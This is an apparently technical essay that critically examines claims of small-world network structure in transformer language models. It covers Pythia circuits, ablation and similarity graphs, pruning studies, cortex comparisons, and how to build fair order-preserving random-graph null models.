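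The triangles most likely come from hubs. If two components connect to the same hub, an edge between them completes a triangle, and a component that connects to two linked hubs forms a triangle with them. Bayat Makou and colleagues report what share of each circuit's edges go to attention heads, to MLPs and to the output (labelled "residual"). For Pythia-160m, we can compare these shares with the eligible graph, whose 11,467 edges match the earlier count for parallel layers. About 80% of the eligible edges into the output survived, and 56% of those into MLPs, but only 8% of those into heads.

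Paths may stay short because of the architecture. An edge into the output changes the prediction directly. An edge into an MLP affects the only MLP in its layer, while an edge into a head affects one of twelve heads. A method that deletes edges with small effects will therefore tend to keep edges into the output and the MLPs, whatever the model has learned.

If we keep every edge in GPT-2 small that begins or ends at an MLP, the embedding or the output, plus a random 5% of the edges between heads, the density is 0.21 and the clustering coefficient C is 0.85. Every component has an edge to the same hubs, so L equals its floor of 1.79. The index is about 4.1. The rule depends only on component type, so the result is the same for a trained and an untrained model.

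The output hub probably also explains much of the path length. In Pythia-70m, almost every surviving component has an edge to the output, which would put nearly any two of them within two steps of each other. In the two largest models, only about 60% to 65% do, and L is further above the floor. But two heads that both write to the output don't exchange information by doing so. The short path between them exists only because the measurement ignores the direction of edges.

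Training could also create hubs. Some heads specialise in copying and attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 100 heads with this pattern among the 1,088 in the five models, concentrated in the part of the circuit that all conditions shared. We wouldn't expect a model with random weights to have such heads. One could run the same deletions on Pythia before its first training step and compare the results to see how much of the clustering depends on these heads.

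Layer banding, a concentration of links between nearby layers, can also raise clustering. It works like the ring of Watts and Strogatz, because if a component's neighbours all come from nearby layers, they are likely to be near each other too. A graph with the shape of Pythia-410m that keeps only the edges between heads and MLPs at most two layers apart has a density of 0.16, and a head in the middle of the model has a clustering coefficient of 0.38. But banding also raises L to 4.3, far above its value in any of the Pythia circuits.

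The circuits show much weaker banding. Edges that skip at least one layer make up 80% of the edges in Pythia-160m's circuits, close to the 81% to 84% in its eligible graph, depending on how we count edges to the embedding and the output. The difference is clearer in Pythia-1.4b, with 84% in the circuits and 91% or 92% in the eligible graph. Edges between neighbouring layers are therefore somewhat overrepresented in the largest model's circuits, but hubs seem to contribute far more to their clustering.

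Whether banding can exist without training depends on how we define the edges. With Wang's scores, randomly oriented weights give every writer-reader pair the same average, no matter how many layers separate them, so untrained weights shouldn't produce bands. If edges instead connect components with similar activity, bands could appear before any training, because two neighbouring layers receive running sums that differ only in the latest few terms, which could make their components behave alike.

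### The same problem in the cortex

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about dense graphs more than a decade ago. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, typical of the small-world findings of the time, mapped a monkey cortex with 2.07 times the clustering of random graphs and 1.06 times their path length, for a small-world index of 1.96. As with the Pythia circuits, the index was high almost entirely because of clustering.

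Many of these maps combined results from hundreds of older experiments, and several studies counted untested connections as absent. *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) reviewed a more systematic survey, in which researchers injected tracers into 29 areas of the macaque cortex and recorded which other areas sent connections there. They found 36% more connections than earlier work had reported. Among the 29 areas, 66% of all possible one-way connections existed, compared with 5% to 25% in the maps that had treated untested connections as absent.

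At a density of 0.66, no pattern of connections can bring L below 1.34. To see what this meant for the small-world hypothesis, Markov and colleagues repeated the experiment of Watts and Strogatz with denser and denser rings of 1,000 nodes. A little rewiring shortened the paths considerably up to a density of about 0.42, but barely shortened them at higher densities because they were already short. They concluded that the cortex isn't a small world of the Watts and Strogatz type.

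The network would remain too dense for shortcuts to matter even without its faintest connections, which, like a transformer's weakest edges, might be too weak to count. Markov and colleagues considered dropping every pathway with fewer than ten labelled neurons per injection on average. The density would fall to 53%, and more than a third of the deleted pathways would be ones that earlier studies had already reported. The estimate for the full network has held up reasonably well since then. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* puts it at 62% after eleven more injections and argues that such a dense network rules out some proposed layouts.

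Zamora-López and Brasselet read similar evidence more favourably. They found that path lengths in maps of the cat, macaque and human cortex, with densities of about 0.3, were only slightly above the floor, and called them "quasi-optimal". The description is accurate, but random graphs with the same densities also reached the floor, so it isn't evidence that evolution selected for short paths. Comparing path lengths with the floor is more informative for sparse networks. The US power grid has paths more than five times as long as its floor, so its layout clearly affects the distances.

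The macaque data also show how clustering can arise from a simple rule. Markov and colleagues found a core of 17 areas in which 92% of the possible connections existed. They then generated random networks in which the chance of a connection fell exponentially with physical distance, because long nerve fibres need more material and energy. These networks had a similar dense core and similar numbers of fully connected groups. When the researchers removed the effect of distance, groups of eight or more areas disappeared. The rule does not depend on what an area does or what the animal has learned. A transformer has no such constraint on long connections, so any banding in its circuits needs a different explanation.

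## Do graphs measured from a running model avoid the problem?

The graphs in the previous sections all start from a transformer's wiring. Even the Pythia circuits consist of the eligible edges left after deletion. Some researchers instead run a model on text and draw edges based on interventions or similar activity. These edges depend on the model's behaviour, so a short path between them might seem to be something the model has learned.

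Graphs measured from a running model often don't avoid the problem. Measuring connections by switching components off can give a path length L of 1 even in a network without residual connections, and measuring them by similarity tends to create triangles. Unlike the eligible graph, however, these graphs can change during training, and those changes need an explanation.

### Total effects and direct effects

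Suppose a writer feeds a middle component, which feeds a reader. We can measure the writer's influence on the reader with zero-ablation, which means running the model twice on the same text, the second time with the writer's output set to zero, and comparing the reader's outputs. Zeroing the writer's output also changes the middle component's output, which in turn changes the reader's. The comparison therefore measures the writer's total effect, through every route. To measure its direct effect, we would remove the writer's output from the reader's input only, and keep the middle component's output as it was in the first run.

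For example, suppose the writer outputs 1 and the middle component doubles it. The reader adds 0.1 times the writer's output to 3 times the middle component's, which makes 6.1. Setting the writer's output to zero reduces the reader's output to 0, so the total effect is 6.1. The direct effect is 0.1. If we draw an edge wherever an effect exceeds 1, total effects give a triangle with an L of 1, while direct effects give a chain with an L of 1.33.

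The writer would have no total effect only if its two routes cancelled exactly, which is very unlikely and here would require a direct multiplier of −6 instead of 0.1. If we keep every edge, a graph of total effects therefore connects every pair of components with any route between them. The version of GPT-2 small without residual connections had 289 edges and a mean distance of 8.68. Its graph of total effects has 11,611 edges and an L of exactly 1, the same as for the real GPT-2 small, so an L of 1 in such a graph doesn't show that the model has residual connections.

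Direct effects distinguish the two models and are easy to measure in a transformer, because the reader's input is a sum. We record every component's output, subtract the writer's term from the reader's input, and rerun only the reader. For the chain, this recovers the 289 edges. For the real GPT-2 small, it recovers the 11,611 eligible edges, so L is again 1, this time because of the wiring. ACDC, the method behind the Pythia circuits, also alters one link at a time.

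In a transformer, then, the two methods give the same graph until we delete weak edges. After that, a graph of total effects can keep an edge between two components that have very little direct influence on each other, because the effects of the indirect routes add up. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* describes the same mixture of direct and indirect effects for states of the residual stream. A small change in an early state reaches a later one partly as an unaltered copy and partly through the layers in between, whose responses depend on every state along the way.

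### Does training make the network more efficient?

Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, used total effects to follow Pythia-14M through training. The model has six layers with four heads each, and Rocchetti analysed 143 checkpoints, copies saved at successive points in training. The only prompt was a passage based on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. The passage mentions the Dursleys several times and breaks off at "The Durs". The model should continue with "ley", which it can copy from earlier in the passage or may have memorised from its training data.

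For pairs of components in different layers, Rocchetti set the earlier component's output to zero and measured the cosine similarity between the later component's new output and its normal output. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Rocchetti drew an edge between a pair if the similarity fell below a threshold. At 0.7, the threshold Rocchetti examined most closely, the later component's output has to turn by more than about 46 degrees for the pair to get an edge.

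The number of edges increased rapidly in the first 20,000 training steps, while the model got much better at predicting "ley". After that, the number of components with any edges began to fall, and between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps the number of edges fell too. Closeness centrality, which is higher for components with shorter paths to the others, rose throughout. Rocchetti concludes that paths became shorter and the network more efficient.

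The architecture can't have caused the rise, because Pythia-14M had the same components and the same eligible edges at all 143 checkpoints. Any change in its graph must come from the weights. This is good evidence against the claim that path lengths only reflect the design, and a study of a single finished model couldn't provide it.

But training can change a graph without arranging it more efficiently. Extra edges usually shorten paths, wherever they are added. Rocchetti found no clear trend in density, but a graph with more nodes also tends to have shorter paths than a smaller one with the same density. The later declines should have had the opposite effect, so the counts may not explain the whole rise. Checking this would require the closeness of random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges at each checkpoint, which Rocchetti doesn't report.

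When NetworkX, the software library Rocchetti used, calculates closeness in a directed graph, it by default counts distances towards a component and multiplies the result by the share of other components that can reach it. Suppose 5 of 29 other components can reach a component, each in one step. Its closeness is 5/29, or 0.17. If 20 can reach it, in 1.5 steps on average, its closeness is 0.46, even though the average path is longer. If Rocchetti kept these defaults, the rise in closeness could mean that more components influenced each other, without any shortening of paths. The defaults would also explain why, in the middle of training, the components that Rocchetti identifies as the best "information spreaders" include the MLP and several heads of the last layer, which have no later component to send anything to.

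Rocchetti describes the graph at the highest threshold, 1.0, as fully connected. Closeness can't change in a graph that always has every possible edge, yet closeness rose at every threshold. Perhaps some early effects were too small for the calculation to register, or the distances were calculated using edge weights.

Some of the other findings follow from the order of the layers. The embedding and the first layer's MLP, later joined by the first layer's attention, had the most outgoing influence, and they also have the most components after them. The most frequent go-betweens on shortest paths included the MLPs of the second, third and fourth layers. In a six-layer model with five components per layer, a component in the third or fourth layer lies between 150 pairs of earlier and later components, compared with 100 in the second or fifth and none in the first or last. Most components never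 served as go-betweens, as we would expect from total effects, since a strong two-step route usually produces a direct edge as well.

The order of the layers doesn't explain why some of these roles changed. Heads in the fourth layer, for instance, became prominent receivers of influence only after about 80,000 steps. Rocchetti's graphs all come from the same passage, so we don't know whether this would also happen with other prompts.

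### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Graphs built from similar activity don't depend on interventions, but the residual stream influences them in a different way. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* derives how similar two states of the stream must be. Let x_i be an earlier state, x_j a later one, and S the sum of everything the layers between them add, so that x_j = x_i + S. Call the length of S relative to x_i ρ, and the angle between S and x_i φ. The cosine similarity of the two states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is

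x_i · (x_i + S) = |x_i|² (1 + ρ cos φ)

and the squared length of the later state is

|x_i + S|² = |x_i|² (1 + 2ρ cos φ + ρ²)

Dividing gives

cosine similarity = (1 + ρ cos φ) / √(1 + 2ρ cos φ + ρ²)

Suppose the layers add a vector half as long as x_i and at right angles to it. Then ρ = 0.5, cos φ = 0, and the similarity is 1/√1.25 = 0.89. The two states are very similar by this measure, even though everything the layers added was new.

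*Connections to network neuroscience* (Nicolini, 2026), a companion to that blog post, describes an example model in which layers 15 to 30 all have a similarity of about 0.95, which it calls a "tightly knit clique". With additions at right angles, the formula gives 0.95 when ρ is 0.33. The clique could therefore appear simply because these layers add little compared with what the stream already contains. The post describes such a plateau as layers passing a state forward without changing it much.

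We can use the formula to see what an untrained model might look like. Suppose each of 12 layers adds a vector half as long as the embedding in a random direction. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between the states after i and j layers (with i smaller than j) is √((4 + i)/(4 + j)). This is 0.97 for the last two states and 0.5 for the embedding and the final state.

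If we connect states with a similarity above 0.8, we get 39 of the 78 possible edges, all between states that are fairly close in depth. The clustering coefficient is 0.76 and L is 1.74. Random graphs with 13 nodes and 39 edges average about 0.49 and 1.52, so σ is about 1.3. The states therefore form a small world by the usual definition, even though these layers have learned nothing.

The blog post also warns that all states in a layer may share a large component, which can dominate the cosine. It recommends subtracting the layer's average before computing the cosine. This removes one source of similarity, but neighbouring states still share most of their terms.

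### Why similarity forms triangles

If X correlates strongly with Y, and Y with Z, then X and Z usually correlate as well. We can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. If X and Y are 37 degrees apart, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z are at most 74 degrees apart, and their correlation is at least 0.28. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš, 2012) gives the more general rule that if the squares of two positive correlations add up to more than 1, the third correlation must also be positive. Physical connections don't follow such a rule, since cables can run from X to Y and from Y to Z without one from X to Z.

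To see how this affects the small-world index, Hlinka and colleagues simulated 100 units and gave each pair a 10% chance of a connection. At every step, a unit's value depended on its own previous value, those of its neighbours, and random noise. After 300 steps, they calculated the correlations between units and kept enough of the strongest to match the density of the original connections. The clustering coefficient rose from 0.108 to 0.236, while L rose only from 2.16 to 2.31. The correlation graph therefore had a σ of 2.04, although the underlying connections were random. The graph of 54 cortical regions in the first section, also built from correlations, happens to have the same σ.

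The bias remains even with unlimited data, so longer recordings wouldn't remove it. Hlinka and colleagues found it in almost all the settings they tried, and it usually became stronger as they kept fewer edges. As in the Pythia circuits, the bias came mostly from clustering, while path lengths stayed close to those of random graphs.

Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, found that applying a threshold to simple correlated data produced many triangles and short paths, but not communities or clustering that stays above zero however large the network gets. If a similarity graph has clear communities, they must come from something else, such as neighbouring layers that share most of their input or heads that have learned related tasks. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, review several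 alternatives to thresholding, which they say "suffers from multiple problems" but is probably still the most widespread method.

### A small-world index that follows reasoning

Huang and colleagues also used a threshold, but with more safeguards than Rocchetti. They gave each model 400 puzzles from DRE-Bench, a benchmark in which models must work out hidden rules, and recorded every attention head's query vectors as the model wrote its answers. They averaged these vectors over each answer, so each head had one vector per puzzle. For each pair of heads, they looked for directions in which the two heads' vectors varied together across the puzzles. They then transformed the correlations to give more weight to those close to 1, and added them up.

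They connected the most similar 25% of pairs. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this gives 130,944 edges. They then calculated the efficiency version of the small-world index, using random graphs in which each head keeps its original number of edges. The table shows the results for seven checkpoints at the benchmark's two easiest levels. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answers.

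| Training step | Loss, level 1 | Index, level 1 | Loss, level 2 | Index, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 113,000 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Before rounding, each checkpoint has a lower loss and a higher index at both levels than the one before it. Across six finished models from the Llama and Qwen families, lower loss also goes with a higher index. At level 1, Llama-3.2-1B has the highest loss and an index of 0.92, while Qwen3-14B has the lowest loss and an index of 1.82.

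These results are harder to dismiss than a rise in closeness. All the Pythia graphs have the same number of heads and edges, and the random graphs allow for heads with unusually many connections. Neither the architecture nor the number of edges can explain why the index more than doubled on level 2. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers of 32 heads, but the index on level 1 is 1.22 for the smaller model and 1.59 for the larger one, so the arrangement of heads and layers can't account for the difference.

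It is less clear what the index measures. Shorter paths probably contribute little. At a density of 0.25, efficiency can't exceed 0.625, and a random graph with 1,024 nodes already reaches that limit, because any two nodes have about 64 neighbours in common. Unless many heads have very few edges, the real graph can't be noticeably more efficient than the random ones, so an index well above 1 has to come from clustering. Values below 1 could mean weak clustering, poor connections between groups of heads, or both, but Huang and colleagues don't report clustering and efficiency separately.

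Six of Pythia-6.9B's seven checkpoints score below 1 at each level, so by the usual criterion the model wasn't a small world for most of its training. The bias that Hlinka and colleagues describe would raise the index, so it doesn't explain these low values. The case for a link with reasoning rests on the index's upward trend, but any quantity that rises steadily during training would put the seven checkpoints in the same order. The index and the loss match less well in the sizes of their changes. On level 2, the loss fell most between steps 65,000 and 71,000, when the index rose by only 0.04. In the last 30,000 steps, the loss hardly changed, but the index had its second-largest increase.

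The comparison would benefit from an untrained model, since the earliest checkpoint is from step 4,000, after Pythia had already processed 8 billion tokens. If the index was 0.9 before training, for example, then training first lowered it and later raised it, which would be hard to reconcile with a simple link to reasoning. This is plausible, since Fernando and Guitchounts found a stronger effect of communities in the untrained OLMo than in the trained models.

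The choice of density also needs more support. Huang and colleagues tried several densities and chose 0.25 because it allowed consistent comparisons between model families, but they don't show results for the other densities. Their tables list standard deviations as high as 0.85 next to an index of 0.68. If both were in the same units, a spread that large would hide the trend. The trend is so regular that the standard deviations are probably in hundredths, but Huang and colleagues don't explain them.

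The checkpoints are also hard to compare because each one generated its own answers. Huang and colleagues left out the benchmark's harder levels because models often fail there, which makes their answers unreliable for studying activity. But even on the easier levels, the early Pythia checkpoints do much worse than the later ones. Some of the rise in the index could therefore come from better answers, with no separate change in how the heads are organised. Recording every checkpoint's activity on the same written answers would remove this difference.

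The similarity score depends on how many directions two heads use as well as on how closely they match, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Sixty directions with a weak correlation of 0.3 give a score of 18.6, while five directions with a correlation of 0.95 give only 9.2. If training changes how many directions the heads use, it will also change the graph, even if no two heads have become more alike.

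The random graphs may be unsuitable as well. Huang and colleagues generate them by swapping edges and cite Hosseini and Kesler for the method, but Hosseini and Kesler advise against such null models for networks of correlations in brain anatomy. Those networks tend to be more clustered than random graphs of the same size and degree because of how researchers construct them. If the bias is similar at every checkpoint, the trend would still hold, but this needs testing.

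### The pruning test

Huang and colleagues also tested their idea by pruning models, which means setting some of their weights to zero. They first divided each graph into communities of similar heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the most important heads had connections concentrated in a few communities. Of the top quarter of heads by importance, 89% had a below-median spread across communities, compared with 37% of the others. The share of connections inside a head's own community was above the median for 49% of the important heads and 24% of the others. These last two figures are puzzling because together they put only 30% of all heads above the median, when it should be about half unless many heads were tied.

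Their pruning method, Small-World Allocation, removes fewer weights from heads with these patterns and from layers that contain many of them. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. With 70% of weights removed from Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 20.1 with their method and 30.1 with uniform pruning, which removes the same share from every layer. Their method also beat two existing allocation methods in all six models and kept the small-world index higher. In Qwen3-14B with half the weights removed, the index fell to 0.80 with uniform pruning but only to 1.14 with their method.

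This makes the graph scores useful for pruning, but it is weaker evidence that small-world organisation supports reasoning. If pruning does less damage, the model's activity will stay closer to the original, and the index probably will too. The two existing methods don't use these graphs, yet they also kept the index higher than uniform pruning did in every model, though sometimes only slightly.

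After pruning, the index no longer ranks the models by ability. With half the weights removed uniformly, Llama-3.2-3B has a higher index than Qwen3-14B, 0.84 compared with 0.80. But Llama-3.2-3B averages 45.5% on a set of standard language tests, while Qwen3-14B averages 57.1%.

The most informative test used the two parts of the method separately on Qwen3-8B. With 70% of weights removed, the head scores alone gave a perplexity of 40.1, worse than uniform pruning, and the layer scores alone gave 30.3, about the same as uniform pruning. The large improvement appeared only when the researchers combined the two. With a second pruning technique, Wanda, the head scores alone were again worse than uniform pruning (97.6 compared with 71.1), though the layer scores alone helped (58.3). The pattern among individual heads inspired the method, but protecting heads on that basis alone didn't preserve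 performance.

Huang and colleagues also built graphs from three other sets of questions, covering school mathematics, science and general knowledge. All three worked about equally well for pruning, reducing perplexity in Llama-3.2-3B from 70.7 to between 49.0 and 50.5. The scores therefore seem to reflect something fairly stable about the model, which could be an organisation it learned or the position of its layers. Testing an untrained model would help to separate the two.

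### Features, tokens and reasoning steps

The argument about residual connections applies to graphs whose nodes are components at different depths. Some studies of small worlds in language models use other kinds of nodes, so the short paths they find need other explanations.

Deng and Jin (2026), in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, study features inside individual MLP layers of Google's Gemma 3. They use transcoders, which re-express each layer's activity as 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Edges connect features that tend to be active together across a million tokens of text. Features in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so the residual stream gives them no direct links. Deng and Jin report small-world structure, communities and hubs, with values similar to those of the cortex. The architecture doesn't guarantee this result, but the tendency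 of correlations to form triangles could still contribute to it.

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses graphs within one layer. The nodes are the coordinates of the layer's hidden state, and each edge is the correlation between two coordinates as the model reads a text. The researchers trained simple predictors to estimate from these correlations how well the model predicted the text. For GPT-2, the best predictor explained 91% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 40% for predictors that used the activity itself. The correlations give a predictor far more inputs, about 590,000 for 768 coordinates, but predictors could still explain over 60% of the variation with only the strongest 1% of edges. A correlation graph can evidently contain a lot of information about a model's performance, but these predictors used the individual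 edges, not an average path length.

*Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) builds a graph whose nodes are the tokens in a passage of 150 to 300 tokens. It connects two tokens if the cosine similarity of their vectors in a given layer is above a threshold. Sayeedi picked two tokens with unrelated meanings in each passage and counted the steps between them. In a late layer of the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a threshold of 0.81, the average was 4.9 steps, but an early layer had no paths. Sayeedi takes this as proof that deep layers form small worlds.

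The evidence is much weaker than that. Only 7.5% of the passages had a path between the two tokens, and the average leaves out the rest. Sayeedi doesn't measure clustering or compare the graphs with random ones. Another table in the paper gives 92.4% instead of 7.5% for the same model, layer and threshold. Vectors in later layers also tend to point in similar directions, as Sayeedi notes when reviewing earlier research. This alone would raise every similarity and could push many pairs over the threshold at once. The early layer isn't a substitute for an untrained model, because it was trained too.

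In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) move further from the wiring by studying the steps a model writes while solving a problem. They averaged the model's hidden states over each line of its reasoning and sorted the results into 200 groups, such as additions or lines that begin with "Wait". Each group is a node, with an edge to the group the model visits next. Unlike a transformer's eligible graph, these graphs can contain loops.

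Minegishi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to reason at greater length. On difficult competition problems, the reasoning model had a higher small-world index but longer paths. The index rose because clustering increased more than path length. In this kind of graph, longer paths are associated with better performance, and the researchers interpret them as a sign of wider exploration.

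Longer answers may account for part of the higher index, because they can visit more nodes and larger graphs tend to have a higher index. Minegishi and colleagues also calculate the values for random graphs from standard formulas instead of generating the graphs. The formula for path length assumes many edges per node, but a line of reasoning that rarely returns to an earlier step has only about two per node.

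## Which random graphs make a fair comparison?

Huang and colleagues compared their graphs of similar heads with random graphs in which every head keeps its original number of edges. The scores for the Pythia circuits came from a comparison with random graphs that match only the total number of edges. Neither kind of random graph preserves the order of the layers, so both can include links that no transformer could have, such as one from layer 9 back to layer 2.

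To find out which properties explain a graph's structure, we can start with a null model that keeps very few of its properties, add one at a time, and see when the random graphs no longer differ from the real one.

### Keeping density, then hubs

The loosest commonly used null model keeps only the numbers of nodes and edges. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) produces such graphs by repeatedly deleting a random edge and adding one between a random unlinked pair of nodes. Comparison with these graphs rules out only density as an explanation.

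A stricter null model also keeps each node's degree, its number of edges. This matters a lot for graphs with hubs, such as the version of GPT-2 small that has every edge to or from an MLP, the embedding or the output, but only 5% of the edges between heads. That graph's small-world index was about 4.1 compared with random graphs of equal density. But 14 of its 158 nodes connect to all 157 others, and they must do so in any graph with the same degrees. Random graphs with matching degrees therefore have nearly all the same triangles, and the index drops to about 1.

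*Detecting local network motifs* (2010) shows a similar gap in a search for small wiring patterns that occur more often than expected by chance. Of its four null models, only the equal-density one gave significantly different p-values. The other three partly accounted for degrees or groups of similar nodes.

### Swapping edges without reversing them

The usual way to keep degrees is to swap the ends of edges. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, describe the procedure for directed graphs. Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, add a condition on order. For a transformer, the combined procedure is:

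1. Pick two edges at random, A→B and C→D.
2. Propose exchanging their readers, which gives A→D and C→B.
3. Reject the proposal if either new edge already exists, or if the architecture doesn't allow it.
4. Otherwise, replace the old edges with the new ones.
5. Count the attempt either way, and repeat.

For example, if four components are numbered in the order they run, the edges 1→3 and 2→4 may become 1→4 and 2→3. Each component keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, and both edges still run forwards. But 1→2 and 3→4 may not become 1→4 and 3→2, because component 2 runs before component 3 and so can't read its output. The first swap would also be ruled out if 2 and 3 were heads in the same layer, since neither could read the other's output.

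Rejected attempts have to count because, if we counted only successful swaps, the procedure would too rarely visit graphs that allow fewer legal swaps. Milo and colleagues found that about 100 attempts per edge is more than enough in practice. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) warns that successive graphs are highly correlated, because each differs from the last by at most one swap, so sampled graphs should be many attempts apart.

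Leaving out the order condition can greatly change the result. The triangle with a tail has the forward edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. The illegal swap above turns 1→2 and 3→4 into 1→4 and 3→2. Nodes 2 and 3 now have edges in both directions, which count as one link when we ignore direction, so the graph becomes a chain of five nodes. C falls from 0.47 to 0 and L rises from 1.7 to 2.

This graph is small enough to list every alternative. The table gives σ for the same five edges under different null models, with C and L measured on the undirected graph.

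| What the random graphs keep | Number of graphs | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of edges | 252 | 1.33 |
| Number of edges at each node | 6 | 1.94 |
| Numbers of incoming and outgoing edges at each node | 11 | 2.88 |
| The same, without directed cycles | 5 | 2.41 |
| The same, with every edge running forwards | 1 | 1.00 |

The last row contains only the original graph. Node 2's one incoming edge can come only from node 1, and node 3's two incoming edges must come from nodes 1 and 2. The remaining edges are 3→4 and 4→5. The triangle follows from the order and the edge counts, yet an ordinary degree-preserving null gives the graph a σ of almost 3.

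The same problem arises at the scale of GPT-2 small. Any four components in sequence can form two forward edges in three ways: 1→2 with 3→4, 1→3 with 2→4, or 1→4 with 2→3. Only the first produces a backward edge when we exchange the readers, so about a third of swaps would be illegal at first. If we kept a random 10% of the model's edges and swapped them freely for a long time, about 12% of them would end up running backwards and another 4% would join heads in the same layer. These estimates use the standard formula for directed random graphs, in which the chance of an edge is proportional to the number of edges leaving the writer times the number entering the reader.

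If we ignore edge direction, free swapping distorts the comparison only slightly. Early components have most of the outgoing edges and late ones most of the incoming edges, so free swapping links the two ends of the model more often and components at the same end less often, which makes triangles rarer. In an idealised model with many evenly linked components, swapping reduces clustering to 26/27 of its original value, so a graph with no structure except its order would get a σ of about 1.04.

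The effect is much larger if paths must follow the direction of the edges. Backward edges let late components reach early ones, so roughly 85% of ordered pairs in the swapped graphs would have a route. In GPT-2 small, that share can't exceed 47%. The model would look inefficient next to the random graphs only because it has no backward edges.

Biologists have also found that accounting for the direction of connections can change whether a network counts as a small world. *Revising clustering and small-worldness in brain networks* (2024) measured several animals' nervous systems with directed, weighted statistics and directed null models. Most no longer qualified as small worlds, including those of the mouse and the worm *C. elegans*, though those of the fruit fly and a tadpole still did. Because the statistics and the null models both changed, we can't tell how much of the difference came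 from the null models.

### Order is more than the absence of loops

A fair comparison needs random graphs whose edges all go from earlier components to later ones. It isn't enough for them to have no directed cycles, as a transformer's graph does. Four of the five acyclic graphs in the table contain at least one backward edge. One of them, 1→2→4→3→5, is acyclic but requires component 4 to run before component 3.

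Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, argue that order is the basic property of most directed acyclic networks and that the lack of cycles follows from it. For example, a scientific paper can cite only papers that already exist. University course prerequisites also form no cycles, but Zuev and Stavrinides (2025), in *Breadth, Depth, and Flux of Course-Prerequisite Networks*, point out that they leave many pairs of courses without a natural order. They sort courses into levels by repeatedly removing those with no remaining prerequisites.

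Goñi and colleagues derive an order in a similar way, by peeling off the nodes with no outgoing edges. This could give the wrong order for a pruned transformer. If a head in layer 2 has kept only its edge to the output, peeling would put it next to the heads of the last layer, and the swaps could then give it input from layer 10. We already know the model's own order, so we should use that instead.

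In *Random acyclic networks* (2009), Karrer and Newman build random graphs by giving each node its numbers of loose incoming and outgoing ends, then taking the nodes in order and joining the ends at random, without swapping edges. They tested the model on citations among 27,221 physics papers. It predicted the chance of a citation between papers of different ages very well, while an ordinary directed random graph was "entirely incompatible" with the data.

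The method is fast, but it sometimes links the same pair of nodes twice. Karrer and Newman can neglect this because their networks are large and sparse. In a transformer graph that keeps 10% of its edges, about one edge in twenty would duplicate another, so swapping edges is safer.

In the cascade model of food webs, ecologists rank the species and let each one eat any lower-ranked species with the same probability. The randomly thinned transformer follows the same model, except that it has no links within layers. Karrer and Newman show that their null model also gives every pair the same chance of a link when outgoing edges become steadily rarer along the order and incoming edges steadily more common. If a circuit's degrees follow this pattern, random thinning already gives the expected L.

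Karrer and Newman reach a similar result for networks that grow by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to those that already have many links. They prove that, once we fix the order and the degrees, the growth process is equally likely to join the loose ends in any possible way. Some researchers had argued, by contrast, that such networks aren't truly random because they contain correlations.

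### When the null keeps too much

An index of 1 means that the null is enough to explain the graph. Training may still have affected the graph by producing the properties that the null keeps.

In the extreme case, the null can't vary at all. The full eligible graph of GPT-2 small already has every edge the architecture allows, so any swap would create an edge that already exists or is illegal. Its σ is therefore exactly 1, as it is for the five-node graph. Goñi and colleagues encountered a milder form of this in a citation network with some very dense regions. Swaps that kept only each paper's total number of links moved about 87% of the links, but swaps that also kept order and direction moved at most about three-quarters.

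They also studied the family tree of cells in *C. elegans*. It looked far from random when the null kept only each cell's total number of links, but not when the null kept the numbers of incoming and outgoing links separately. Almost every cell has exactly one parent, so any graph with the same number of incoming links per cell is also a family tree. The second result therefore doesn't show that cell division has no structure.

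A less obvious limitation of the order-preserving null is that it can't show whether training made links longer or shorter on average, because swaps don't change the total length of the links. The edges 1→3 and 2→4 each span two positions. After the swap, they span three and one, so the total is still four. The same holds for every swap, because the total is the sum of the readers' positions minus the sum of the writers' positions, and neither sum changes.

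Karrer and Newman's null model also cannot reveal a bottleneck. They call the number of edges that cross a given point in the order the "flux" and show that the degrees alone determine it. For citations between opinions of the US Supreme Court, the flux dips at three points, which match well-known shifts in the court's legal philosophy. Every random graph in their null would have the same three dips. If training created a bottleneck halfway through a language model, we would have to look for it in the degrees or compare the model's graph with a less constrained null.

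We can go further and fix the number of edges for each pair of layers and component types, such as heads in layer 3 to heads in layer 7. The null then moves edges only within these groups, which rules out layer banding and a general preference for MLPs or the output as explanations. The comparison now tests whether it matters which heads in layer 3 connect to which heads in layer 7.

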